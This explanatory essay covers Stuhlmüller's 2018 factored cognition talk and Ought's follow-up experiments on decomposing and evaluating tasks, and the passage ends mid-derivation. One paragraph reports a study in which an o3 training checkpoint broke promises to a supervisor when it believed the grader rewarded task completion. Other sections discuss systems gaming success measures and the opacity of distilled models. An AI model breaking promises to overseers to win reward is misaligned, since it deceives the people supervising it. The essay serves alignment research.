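# Andreas Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk and post on factored cognition

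## What did the talk ask, and why did it matter for AI alignment?

Factored cognition is the research question of whether, and how, people or machines can do complex thinking by splitting it into small, meaningful pieces. In the version that concerns AI, each piece goes to a different worker, who has perhaps fifteen minutes for it and sees only a small part of the problem. Ought (2018), the non-profit that ran the project, described these workers in a progress update as agents "who don't know the big picture". Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, presented the question to AI researchers in spring 2018. The transcript of his talk, *Factored Cognition* (Stuhlmüller, 2018), gives the motive, a design for the workers' tool and a list of problems to try it on, but hardly any results.

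AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. A person can train a system by demonstrating a task only if they can do the task, and by grading the system's attempts only if they can judge them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that no single person can do either well for some tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. The talk's question matters for alignment because if many short, ordinary judgements could add up to a good answer on such a task, they could also supply the training signal that one person can't.

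Ought was new at the time. Stuhlmüller had come to it from Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of $525,000. That grant and another from Paul Christiano were meant to pay for up to three new staff and one to three years of work. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had devised the training scheme that the talk relies on, and he sat on Ought's board with Owain Evans. Stuhlmüller presented the project as joint work with the two of them and with Ozzie Gooen, Ben Rachbach, Andrew Schreiber and Ben Weinstein-Raun. He gave versions of the talk at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley on 25 April, at a seminar of DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 24 May, and at FHI again the next day.

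On 5 December the transcript appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites, as part of *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence of posts that Christiano had started on 29 October. An introductory note recommends the talk as a clear explanation of the ideas behind that training scheme. So most forum readers encountered factored cognition as part of a plan for building AI, and Stuhlmüller later had to distinguish factored cognition from that plan.

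### Supervising results or supervising reasoning

Stuhlmüller first described how most researchers who explicitly aimed at general AI worked at the time. They put agents into complex environments, such as simulated physical worlds or the game of Go, and trained them to succeed at tasks there. He called this external supervision. The trainers judge only what the agent achieves, and the agent's way of making decisions develops implicitly during training. In his account, alignment is a property of that decision-making process, of what the system is "trying to do", and under external supervision nobody directly observes or controls it. He granted that tools for looking inside a trained network would help to diagnose failures, but unless trainers could also use those tools during training, they might still have an architecture that is hard to align.

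Later evidence supports Stuhlmüller's diagnosis. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They gave copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what the automatic grader rewards, and found that later checkpoints tended to follow those beliefs more strongly. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The evidence comes from a single training run and doesn't test Stuhlmüller's remedy, but it is a fairly direct case of his worry,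 because the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards.

As a remedy, he proposed internal supervision, in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning as well as the answers. He named one notable precedent, Neural Programmer-Interpreters, networks that learn from the individual steps of a program's execution. He also recognized that few people worked this way because much of AI's appeal over ordinary programming is that nobody has to specify how to solve the problem.

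The steps he had in mind would codify reasoning that people would endorse, rather than copy everyday thinking. Writing thought down in small steps changes it anyway. Some of the reasoning is formal, such as probability theory and expected-value calculation, and some consists of rules of thumb and sanity checks that hold only locally. A system built from such steps would also inherit people's uncertainty about hard questions, such as which decision theory is right or what the right way to learn human values is, and its builders could put off settling them.

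The safety argument is only that, if a person would endorse every step, a bad outcome can only come from a sequence of endorsed steps. Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour. A long chain of reasonable steps can lead to an outcome that none of the people who approved a step would have chosen. He still thought it was "a much better starting point". He expected practical systems to mix both kinds of supervision, and he argued for work on the internal kind partly because so few people were doing it.

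A system that only imitates human reasoning can't surpass it. In most areas where engineers have automated some kind of thinking, though, machines have surpassed people, often by a wide margin, so an approach based on imitation needs an account of how it could do the same. Training a system to deliberate also requires a clear task, data and an objective. Go has all three (choosing a move, recorded games and winning), but deliberation doesn't. Stuhlmüller proposed question-answering as the task, recorded actions of people working on small pieces of a question as the data, and actions that people would endorse after deliberation as the objective. He pointed out that as the system gets better at deliberating, it improves the standard that trainers hold it to, so the training signal might always stay ahead of the system.

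### Amplification, distillation and HCH

The account of how imitation could exceed human ability comes from Christiano, and it alternates two operations.

Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it ask copies of itself sub-questions. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) gives the example of a person who has several copies of an AI assistant. The person asks one copy to find a time for the team's meetings, another to work out lunch and another to balance the client's budget, then combines their answers. The group makes better decisions than one copy would, but it is slower and uses more computation. If the helpers get helpers of their own, and so on, the tree of agents grows exponentially with its depth and soon becomes too large to run.

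Distillation deals with the cost. Researchers train one fast model to give the answers that the slow group would give. In iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification or IDA, the person then works with copies of this new model, a further model learns to reproduce the better answers of the new group, and the cycle repeats. With H for the human and A for the current model, each round is

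A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

The cycle approaches an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an unlimited tree of humans in which each can put sub-questions to further humans, who can do the same. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) shows that if training consists of imitating the human together with the current model, then with unlimited data, model size and training time the model would end up answering as HCH does. The transcript of the talk does not use the name HCH. Stuhlmüller comes closest to it when he describes a system that answers as H would with "a large number of well-resourced assistants".

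Factored cognition belongs to the amplification half. A faithful copy of a tree of people can't solve a problem that the tree can't solve, so the scheme depends on how capable such trees are. Cotra lists three properties that iterated amplification seems to need: distillation preserves alignment, amplification preserves alignment, and at least some people can reach arbitrarily high capability by delegating to assistants. She writes that Ought was gathering evidence on whether amplification preserves alignment and on how far delegation can go.

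Christiano and colleagues ran the training cycle in 2018 on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to split up the problems. They said explicitly that their results provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions.

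### The two open questions

Stuhlmüller asked two questions about decomposition. In these questions, a "workspace" is one question together with the notes, sub-questions and answers that a single worker sees for a short time.

1. Can factored cognition recover what a single human can do when working over time, for essentially all important tasks?
2. If so, can it exceed the capability of other systematic approaches to problem-solving, given large enough budgets, meaning enough small workspaces in large enough trees?

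He gave an equivalent form of question 2: do enough rounds of amplification reach essentially arbitrary capability?

Question 1 is about what is lost when a task is split among workers. Someone who spends a month on a problem remembers dead ends, picks up concepts and develops a feel for what will work, and none of this reaches the next worker unless somebody writes it down. The phrase "essentially all important tasks" sets a high standard. No list of successes could quite show that it had been met, and one important kind of task that resists splitting would count heavily against it. Question 2 is about whether scaling up improves the results. If the answer to question 1 were yes but the answer to question 2 were no, the method would take more labor to do the work of one careful expert, which is little help with tasks that no expert can judge.

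The set-up is computationally universal, because workers can carry out the steps of any algorithm, for instance by acting as the interpreter of a programming language. Stuhlmüller could therefore rule out in advance that the set-up would fail because it couldn't run some algorithm. If it fails on a problem, the workers have failed to come up with the right program by putting short tasks together, so the open questions are about how to find that program.

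### The challenge problems

Ought planned to study both questions on problems that seemed especially likely to break the approach.

Tricky puzzles in mathematics and programming were one kind of problem that might be hard to divide among many people. People sometimes give up on such a puzzle and find the solution in the shower the next morning. Whatever led to the solution took place in one person's mind overnight, but in Stuhlmüller's setup no one could spend more than fifteen minutes on the problem. Hubinger later identified the same weakness, arguing that if trees of people cannot reproduce flashes of insight, and the important problems need them, then a system trained to imitate such trees won't be good enough to compete.

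Textbook exercises are a hard case because solving them usually depends on earlier learning. A student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier ones and built up concepts and heuristics from them. A worker who sees the problem without that background lacks these, so the group has to replace a gradual, mostly unconscious process with an explicit one. Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how to do this. He suggested starting with detailed written representations of what the relevant parts of the book mean, which later workers could query.

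The difficulty with fact-checking is that it relies on tacit judgement. People who assess a politician's statement seem to make many small updates to an internal picture they can't fully inspect, and they use heuristics they find hard to put into words. Ought wanted to know whether a group that has to combine all its evidence explicitly could match or beat them.

The remaining two problems relate to systems that Ought hoped would come later. A personal question such as "Where should I go on vacation?" needs a dialogue, in which the situation changes with each reply, whereas the other examples in the talk are one-off problems. Stuhlmüller believed he knew in the abstract how to handle this and wanted to try it. The other problem, prioritising tasks for a user, was meant to exercise reasoning about strategy. The user has to decide what to work on next, and so do the workers when they divide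 up their own effort, so the same kind of reasoning could serve both. This matters most for question 2, because the success of a very large tree can't depend on its first worker happening to pick a good way to split the problem.

### What would happen at very large scale

If the challenge problems went well, the next questions would be about the "human policy", Stuhlmüller's term for the rule that takes what a worker sees and returns what the worker does next. He thought that for a system to go far beyond its human trainers, the policy probably couldn't rely on most of what people know about particular subjects. For example, native speakers can simply say whether one sentence contradicts another, but that doesn't extend to a language that none of the workers know. The policy might instead contain abstract knowledge about how to reason, or about causes, evidence, agents and logic, but he left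 this as a question. He also did not know how large the policy would be. It might be small enough to treat as a table of situations and responses, or it might cover so many domains that only sophisticated machine learning could imitate it.

Stuhlmüller's safety questions were about what happens when a machine applies the learned policy an enormous number of times. He asked what instructions the people generating the training data would need to follow for the system to stay corrigible, meaning that it keeps accepting correction from people, even with extremely large amounts of computation. He also asked whether the system's behaviour would be chaotic, so that two groups of careful people who wrote slightly different instructions might get systems that behave in entirely different ways. Alternatively, there might be what he called a "basin of attraction", where every careful way of setting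 up the system leads to much the same behaviour. The argument for internal supervision depends on something like this basin, because endorsing each step provides little assurance if small differences among the endorsed steps determine the result of a very long computation.

### What Stuhlmüller would have said differently

In a comment under the forum post, Stuhlmüller listed changes he would make, including being more precise about the term "factored cognition". It refers to the research question of whether and how complex cognitive tasks split into relatively small, meaningful pieces. This question is relevant to alignment, but it is not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if complex tasks do split this way, someone still needs a way to use that to train aligned systems, such as the rest of iterated amplification. Factored cognition also has uses outside alignment, for example in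 tools that help people delegate thinking to one another.

He would also change how the talk explains training. He would describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning, because imitation is easier to explain but probably not competitive, and he would hint at why the approach might not need an unreasonable amount of hand-made data. He also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which show people splitting fairly concrete problems, such as a rough numerical estimate. For problems far beyond the person in charge, the workers would in effect have to specify general algorithms for learning and for reasoning with concepts. That seems harder to get right, so the examples are weak evidence on question 2.

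The correction with the largest consequences is to internal supervision, where he said the talk had mixed up three ideas:

- *Approval-directed agents*: researchers train a model to work in a workspace that people can read, taking steps that an expert, perhaps with AI help, would approve.
- *Distillation*: researchers train a model to reproduce the answers of a large tree of experts. The result is a big neural network that replicates the tree's inputs and outputs and none of its individual steps. It could not imitate the steps directly, because the tree would probably be exponentially large and so nobody ever runs it in full.
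- *Transparency*: the overseer checks, perhaps with tools for interpreting neural networks, that the distilled model is a faithful version of what the tree showed it.

Only an approval-directed agent reasons in steps that people can read and approve one at a time. With a distilled model, trainers again see a network's answers but not its reasoning, which is the situation Stuhlmüller had set out to avoid. Its training answers come from a better source, a process made of endorsed steps, but transparency tools would have to establish whether the network reaches them for acceptable reasons.

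## How would many workers with little context answer one question, and how would that become an AI system?

At first the scheme needs no machine learning. People answer questions through a simple program that records every action they take, and researchers later train models on the records. *Factored Cognition* covers both stages, although Stuhlmüller said anything beyond basic automation was outside Ought's scope at the time.

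### The workspace

A worker opens a workspace that contains one question. The worker can reply to it, edit a scratchpad of intermediate results and ideas about how to go on, or ask a sub-question. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different worker, who has the same three options, so the questions form a tree with the original question at its root. Each workspace also has a budget that the worker divides among the sub-questions, which limits the tree's size.

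Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Together with the time limit, this isolation guarantees that nobody gradually builds up an understanding of the problem that the records don't show. It also makes the work harder than it is for one person who splits a problem and answers all the sub-questions, because that person remembers what each one is for. In July 2018 Ought had not yet run even a basic experiment with several people, so none of the talk's examples came from isolated workers. Ought thought it should have run one by then, and planned one with about five participants and a manager to hand out the tasks, to learn with little effort how much difficulty true isolation adds.

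Plain text limits what workers can ask. A worker couldn't ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, because the question would have to include the novel, and couldn't delegate an essay about architecture, because the essay would be too long to return. Stuhlmüller's solution was pointers, short references to large objects. A message can mix ordinary text with pointers to other messages, which can also contain pointers, and a worker opens only the parts that matter. Pointers and short time limits push people to work more like a program. For example, one worker might receive a list and an instruction, and pass the instruction on for each item without knowing what the items are.

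Stuhlmüller described the whole system with two functions. The human policy H takes a context, meaning a frozen version of a workspace, and returns one action, which should take a person a few minutes at most. The transition function T takes the context and the action and returns a set of new contexts. One step of the system is therefore

c → T(c, H(c)).

If the action is to ask a sub-question, T returns two contexts. One is the old workspace with a reference to the new sub-question added, and the other is a fresh workspace for the sub-question. Repeating the step grows the tree, and the original question should gradually get a better answer as more sub-answers arrive. The policy is stateless, which means that the action depends only on what the context shows. Anyone could therefore take over a workspace halfway through. (This treats all workers as identical, which Stuhlmüller said was obviously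 false but made the problem simpler.)

In other designs, workers might be able to ask clarifying questions. Ought had also adapted parts of ALBA, an earlier design of Christiano's in which a worker types commands. These include `ask`, `reply`, `view`, which opens a pointer, and `reflect`, which returns a pointer to the worker's current context. A worker who is stuck can use `reflect` to pass that entire context to someone else and ask what to do next.

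### A multiplication, step by step

Arithmetic is about the easiest nontrivial case. Suppose the question is 47 × 36, and each sub-question uses one unit of budget.

| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| A | "What is 47 × 36?", an empty scratchpad, a budget of 4 | Notes that 47 = 40 + 7 and 36 = 30 + 6, then asks four sub-questions |
| B | "What is 40 × 30?" | Replies 1,200 |
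| C | "What is 40 × 6?" | Replies 240 |
| D | "What is 7 × 30?" | Replies 210 |
| E | "What is 7 × 6?" | Replies 42 |
| F | The original question, A's note, the four sub-questions and their answers | Adds the answers and replies 1,692 |

This takes five workspaces and ten actions: one note, four sub-questions and five replies. B, C, D and E never learn that anyone wants to know 47 × 36. F doesn't have to be the same person as A, because everything F needs is in the workspace.

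F also can't notice a mistake by B, C, D or E without redoing the work. If C had replied 280, F would have added the numbers correctly and answered 1,732. To guard against this, A could set aside some budget to ask a second worker the same sub-question, which would make the answer more reliable but the tree larger.

For very large numbers, even the question would be too long to read. Workers would then need to store each number as a nested structure of pointers and open a few digits at a time.

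### Any algorithm, if somebody can find it

The same pattern works for much more than multiplication. To add up a long list, a worker asks for the first number, asks another worker for the sum of the rest, and adds the two answers. Each new worker does the same with a list one item shorter, until a worker gets an empty list and answers zero. Programmers in languages such as Lisp write the calculation almost exactly this way.

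The interpreter that makes the set-up universal follows this pattern too. *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a textbook, shows how to write one that breaks an expression into parts, finds the value of each part and combines the values. Each step is small enough for a workspace, so workers can run programs they don't understand.

But universality doesn't help workers find the right program, and nobody can give them one for a question such as whether a city should build a new hospital.

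Like the multiplication, some of the talk's other examples start from a known procedure. In one, workers roughly estimate a quantity by combining upper and lower bounds for its components. In another, they update probabilities on new information by listing every possible outcome with its probability, dropping the outcomes that the information rules out, and rescaling the rest to add up to one. The second procedure is correct but quickly becomes impractical as variables are added, since 30 yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion combinations. Stuhlmüller was happy with procedures like this because he expected that a trained model would approximate their results with little computation and nobody would run them in full.

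He was relatively optimistic about causal reasoning for a similar reason. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed explicit algorithms for working out the effects of an intervention, and Stuhlmüller could imagine workers following them in steps that each make sense on their own and slightly simplify the problem.

### Problems without an obvious split

Language is harder, because people understand it without following any procedure they could write down. Stuhlmüller suggested splitting understanding into a very large number of small tasks, to avoid relying on the workers' own grasp of a language. They might start by computing the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. A ten-word sentence has 55 unbroken sub-phrases, which form 1,485 pairs, and workers would also have to work out the meaning of each sub-phrase. He conceded that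 finding the right way to split the task is substantially harder than doing the task.

The written representations he suggested for textbook problems would work similarly. Workers would build them from nested pointers, and later workers could ask whether a proposition with one meaning implies a proposition with another. These representations might replace some of what a student learns from the earlier chapters, but they convey facts and definitions better than they convey a sense of which method to try, which is a large part of what the exercises teach.

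Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the project resembles Good Old-Fashioned AI (GOFAI), which tried to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. He said that the project was trying to succeed where GOFAI had failed, and that its main advantage was that it could accept computations that grow exponentially, so a method that GOFAI researchers had to reject as too slow might still be good enough to define the answers that a model learns. But GOFAI researchers also struggled to state everyday knowledge as rules, and more computing power doesn't solve that problem. Ought's workers can partly avoid it by using ordinary language and judgement within each step, but the more a system relies on these, the less it can go beyond what its workers already know.

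Stuhlmüller called meta-reasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, "in some ways the most important" example. Before splitting a hard problem, a worker asks, "What approach should we take to this problem?" The worker then uses a second sub-question to ask for the result of applying that approach to the problem. With a small budget, the answer to the first sub-question might be an obvious plan, but with a large one, a tree of workers could compare plans, look for precedents and return something the first worker would never have considered. Workers can also go up another level and ask how to search for approaches.

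If meta-reasoning works, the result no longer depends on one person's first idea, and it is the talk's best candidate for how a large tree could do more than a small one. But there was little evidence for it. When a reader asked in the comments whether the log of the meta-reasoning example was public, the reply was that it showed little more than the screenshot in the talk and that fuller versions were planned. Stuhlmüller later admitted to a "sleight of hand", which matters most here because somebody already knows a good way to split up the multiplication problem, whereas workers on a very hard problem would have to find one.

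### From recorded actions to a trained model

The first step towards automation is memoisation, which means storing results and reusing them. Before showing a context to a person, the program checks whether anyone has seen exactly the same context before, and if so it repeats the recorded action. After the multiplication above, nobody would need to answer "What is 7 × 6?" again. One reader compared this to dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves each recurring sub-problem once and keeps the result. Memoisation could save a lot of work when many workspaces do routine things, such as checking whether a list is empty, but a single changed word prevents a match.

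Next, a model could imitate what people would do in contexts that are new but similar. No model in 2018 could do this for questions in general, so the model would have to detect when its prediction was uncertain and leave those contexts to a person. Stuhlmüller wanted very few false positives, because mistakes accumulate. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without a mistake.

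A separate project, Predicting Slow Judgments, studied whether models can predict people's considered judgements and estimate how reliable each prediction is. It collected 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Stuhlmüller reported that the team had so far found it hard to make non-trivial predictions. The dataset had serious limitations, so I wouldn't conclude much from this about what models could do, even then.

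Even if software imitates single actions well enough to handle most of them, the human work still grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Automating a fixed share of the actions only divides that work by a constant. Suppose a tree starts with one workspace and doubles at each of 20 steps. It then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 workspaces, and at 15 minutes each they take about 262,000 hours, or some 130 years of full-time work. If software handles 90% of the actions, people still have to put in about 26,000 hours. Four more doublings bring the human work to more than 400,000 hours, which is more than the original tree took without software.

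To escape this, a model has to replace whole subtrees, which is the purpose of distillation. In the first round, a person answers questions with the help of two other people, making three workspaces. Researchers then train a model to give the group's answers. In the second round, a person works with two copies of that model. Each copy stands in for three workspaces, so these three nodes answer as a tree of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 workspaces would. The next round corresponds to 15 workspaces, and round k to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. After 19 rounds, three nodes give the answers of a tree with just over a million workspaces, if every distillation was faithful.

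Stuhlmüller said that training a model only on pairs of questions and answers would not be enough to meet this condition. He expected distillation to need adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make the model fail, and tools that let the overseeing group examine the inside of the model. In rich domains it would also need much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and he thought distillation would almost certainly not work in some domains. In practice, one system might be the helper and the learner at once, so training wouldn't go through separate rounds.

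Stuhlmüller's later preference for reinforcement learning changes the tree's role. Under imitation, the model learns to copy answers the tree produces, whereas under reinforcement learning the model proposes an answer and the tree provides the reward. The model can then find answers the tree would never have produced, which is presumably why he expected the method to be more competitive. But the tree now has to recognise good answers to questions it might not be able to answer, while the model is learning to get high scores from it.

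Getting enough training data is also a problem. Each question requires only three nodes, but researchers need many questions in each round, and Stuhlmüller's talk left open how to automate subtrees without an exponentially large dataset. He gave a reason for optimism in a follow-up comment. An expert who splits a problem is in effect specifying an algorithm, which researchers can apply to very large outside datasets to generate more sub-questions and answers. For example, if an expert works out how to check one claim against one document, the same series of sub-questions might work for millions of documents. This produces far more data from the same expert work, but it also repeats any flaw in the expert's method. He added that researchers could first train the model on a different problem, such as predicting natural language, which developers of large language models now do routinely.

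### Why split the work if the model never learns the steps?

A reader objected in the comments that the plan looks circular. The goal is to teach a model aligned reasoning, which is difficult if the training data consists of high-level questions and answers, so people write down their reasoning in small steps. For some tasks, these steps take exponential time, so researchers train a model on the tree's inputs and outputs to avoid the delay. The training data is then high-level questions and answers again, which the small steps were supposed to avoid.

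The reader also thought that if the model only learns from the top of the tree, a small group of experts could supply the same kind of data more efficiently by discussing the question in the normal way, with all the context they want. The reader accepted that splitting makes sense when a task is too difficult for one person, but it seemed pointless to break up a question that a person could answer and then discard the pieces.

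According to a reply, the first section of Christiano's July 2019 post *Ought: why it matters and ways to help* answers the question. That section is about factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging an answer. Christiano imagines someone who wants to reward experts for good work on hard problems but can't tell good work from bad. He asks whether this person could divide the judging into smaller pieces, give the pieces to other experts, and use the same method to reward good work on those.

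Stuhlmüller describes an experiment in which a judge gets a question about a long article but may read only a few hundred characters of text. An honest expert gives a good answer, a malicious expert gives a bad one, and the judge has to choose between them. To decide, the judge can ask sub-questions, such as what the best reason is to prefer the first answer. The honest expert answers each sub-question as well as possible, but the malicious expert can offer a bad answer to any of them, and the experimenters then repeat the whole contest on that sub-question. If bad sub-answers get past the judging and lead to the wrong final choice, the malicious expert wins and the experiment has failed. At the time, Christiano's best guess about how to address alignment could "literally involve" training AI systems to replace the people in this set-up.

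I think this answers the point about the cheaper option, at least for hard tasks. A group of experts can replace the tree only if somebody can tell whether to trust what they say, and in Christiano's case nobody can. The tree is meant to make the top-level judgement trustworthy, and a model can benefit from a trustworthy judgement without seeing the steps behind it. The only reason Christiano's section gives for splitting questions that one person could answer is practice. He calls the reading limit an artificial restriction and a warm-up for cases where experts know things they can't explain to a single judge in a reasonable time.

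*Factored Cognition* gives two reasons to keep questions and answers to a sentence or two. Short messages make automation easier, and they reduce one class of security vulnerabilities. The first reason matters mainly while a model is copying individual actions, and much less once the model replaces whole subtrees. The second still applies after distillation, because a person in a later round has to read what the model writes, and a short answer leaves less room for manipulation. But Stuhlmüller thought the right amount of detail was probably at least slightly more than his examples showed, and he wanted to settle the question through experiments with people.

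The circularity remains, because a better standard for training still doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. Christiano considers what he calls the best case, in which a trained system behaves like an expert with an incentive to score well. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that training produces a system with its own misaligned aims.

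## What happened when people and language models tried it?

Between the talk and the forum post, from September to November 2018, Ought had volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document of notes to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. A relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

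The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked on them for a total of 48 hours and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, on each problem. Ought thought that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem, so many relays stopped before a lone programmer would have been sure to finish.

The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for close to seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player stopped. The program and the problem were too large for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes. Reading alone could take up a whole turn. One player remembered opening a ten-page document of past attempts with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job,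 such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Splitting the work meant that players had to write down what they had learned, and their successors had to spend part of their ten minutes reading it.

Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than working alone. It hadn't compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said in the comments that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could explain the poor results. Relay players also weren't isolated from one another as they would be in the talk's design, because they worked in sequence and could read everything their predecessors had left.

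### From producing answers to judging them

Relay split up the work of producing an answer, which Ought calls factored generation. In March 2019 Ought switched its experiments to judging answers, which it calls factored evaluation. A participant might have to list the nouns in a sentence under factored generation, but only has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer under factored evaluation.

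Ought had found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree when workers had to produce the answer. It also saw little point in using decomposition to reproduce what experts or conventionally trained models could already do, as long as somebody could judge the results. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with Sudoku. The last reason was that, in machine learning, an example of a good answer doesn't show how bad a model's own, different answer is, whereas a judgement between two answers can serve as a reward.

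The reading game that Christiano had described, with one honest and one malicious expert, became the main experiment. A judge had to work out, for example, what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Neither expert could lie about what the review said or where, so the judge could trust only quotes. Each sub-question went to a new judge, until a judge answered without asking any.

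These trees also grew too large. If every judge uses all six questions, a contest with three levels below it contains 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judgements. After more than two months, 22 participants had worked through 195 assignments and 42 sub-questions in one tree, and the top question still had no answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agree to follow a single branch and each concedes the other's answers elsewhere.

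Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. It had expected people playing to win to find good ways of questioning the experts, but many found tactics suited to Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Ought's own staff also found it hard to come up with more general strategies. One strategy, from Christiano and William Saunders, applied the talk's idea of meta-reasoning to the contest by having the judge ask the experts what procedure to use to compare the answers, and then follow it. Ought thought this was promising, but didn't think any of the strategies was sufficient on its own.

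### Film reviews, one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published a more controlled test, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using sub-claims and quotes, and another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was, given the evidence they saw. They made 2,722 judgements on 49 claim trees, with at least four judges for each step.

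Ought combined the judgements with a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree passes. Ought decided whether a step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold.

| Depth | What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
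| 1 | The claim, with quotes for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step: a sub-claim with quotes, or the claim with its sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The rows for depths 0 and 1 apparently include two trees that Ought left out of its main analysis.)

The accuracy figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought fitted the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. Under two other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 0.59 and 0.55, and rejecting every claim would score 0.51. The gain from depth 1 (33 of 51 correct) to depth 2 (34 of 49) is also too small to mean much, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to work from.

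The weakest-link rule keeps false claims out because a misleading argument fails if judges catch a flaw in any step. But a true claim also fails if judges wrongly doubt any step, and the average depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps. Of the 24 true claims, 14 failed. Ought had expected judges to make occasional mistakes that using several judges could correct, but found that judges disagreed widely about the same step.

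More judges wouldn't help if they all lack the same fact. The study's most informative failure involved a false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the rest of the review made this fairly clear, for instance by calling one of them a college graduate. But these hints were spread across the review, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters. Splitting the task therefore caused the error, even though the quotes were genuine and the reading of them was sensible.

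Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually be reliable for a wider range of claims. Evans (2020) announced the study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* on LessWrong, where the researcher Wei Dai later called the experiments inconclusive and asked whether there had been any more. The next outputs listed after this study on Ought's *Factored Cognition* page are a software library and a tutorial, both released in September 2022, for writing programs that use language models.

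### Models before 2025

In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues wrote the decompositions for their five toy problems themselves. To apply a permutation 2k times, for example, their algorithm splits the task into applying it k times and then applying it k more times to the result. The model that learned to imitate this splitting never saw the whole problem. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm for each problem, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The final models learned almost as quickly as under ordinary training, but used about twice as much computation per question. Learning to split a problem thus took far fewer examples than learning to solve it, at least when somebody had already written a correct split.

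In 2019 Ought fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions into sub-questions. Using Google searches to answer the sub-questions, the system correctly answered about 30% of a set of compound questions, such as which role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. For numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a frog, its steps matched human ones 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

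By 2022 Stuhlmüller's internal supervision had become "process-based" supervision. Ought argued for supervising the steps of a system's reasoning because systems trained on results will eventually game the measure of success, and because results for long-range questions are often unavailable. It called factored cognition the fundamental problem to solve to make this kind of supervision work. It also acknowledged that end-to-end training had beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

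One of the September 2022 releases was ICE, a library for writing programs that make many language-model calls and for inspecting each call. People designed the decompositions and reworked the parts that failed. Compared with less decomposed programs, the resulting programs raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers. These are large gains on realistic tasks, but the designers saw the whole task and where the programs failed, which no worker in the talk's design can do.

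### A million steps on a given plan

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest error-free decomposition. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt for each call contained the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The researchers therefore supplied both the plan and the division into steps, and each call only carried out one step.

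A single uncorrected mistake would have ruined the solution. For each move, the system therefore collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confusion. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance of getting all s steps right is

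P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

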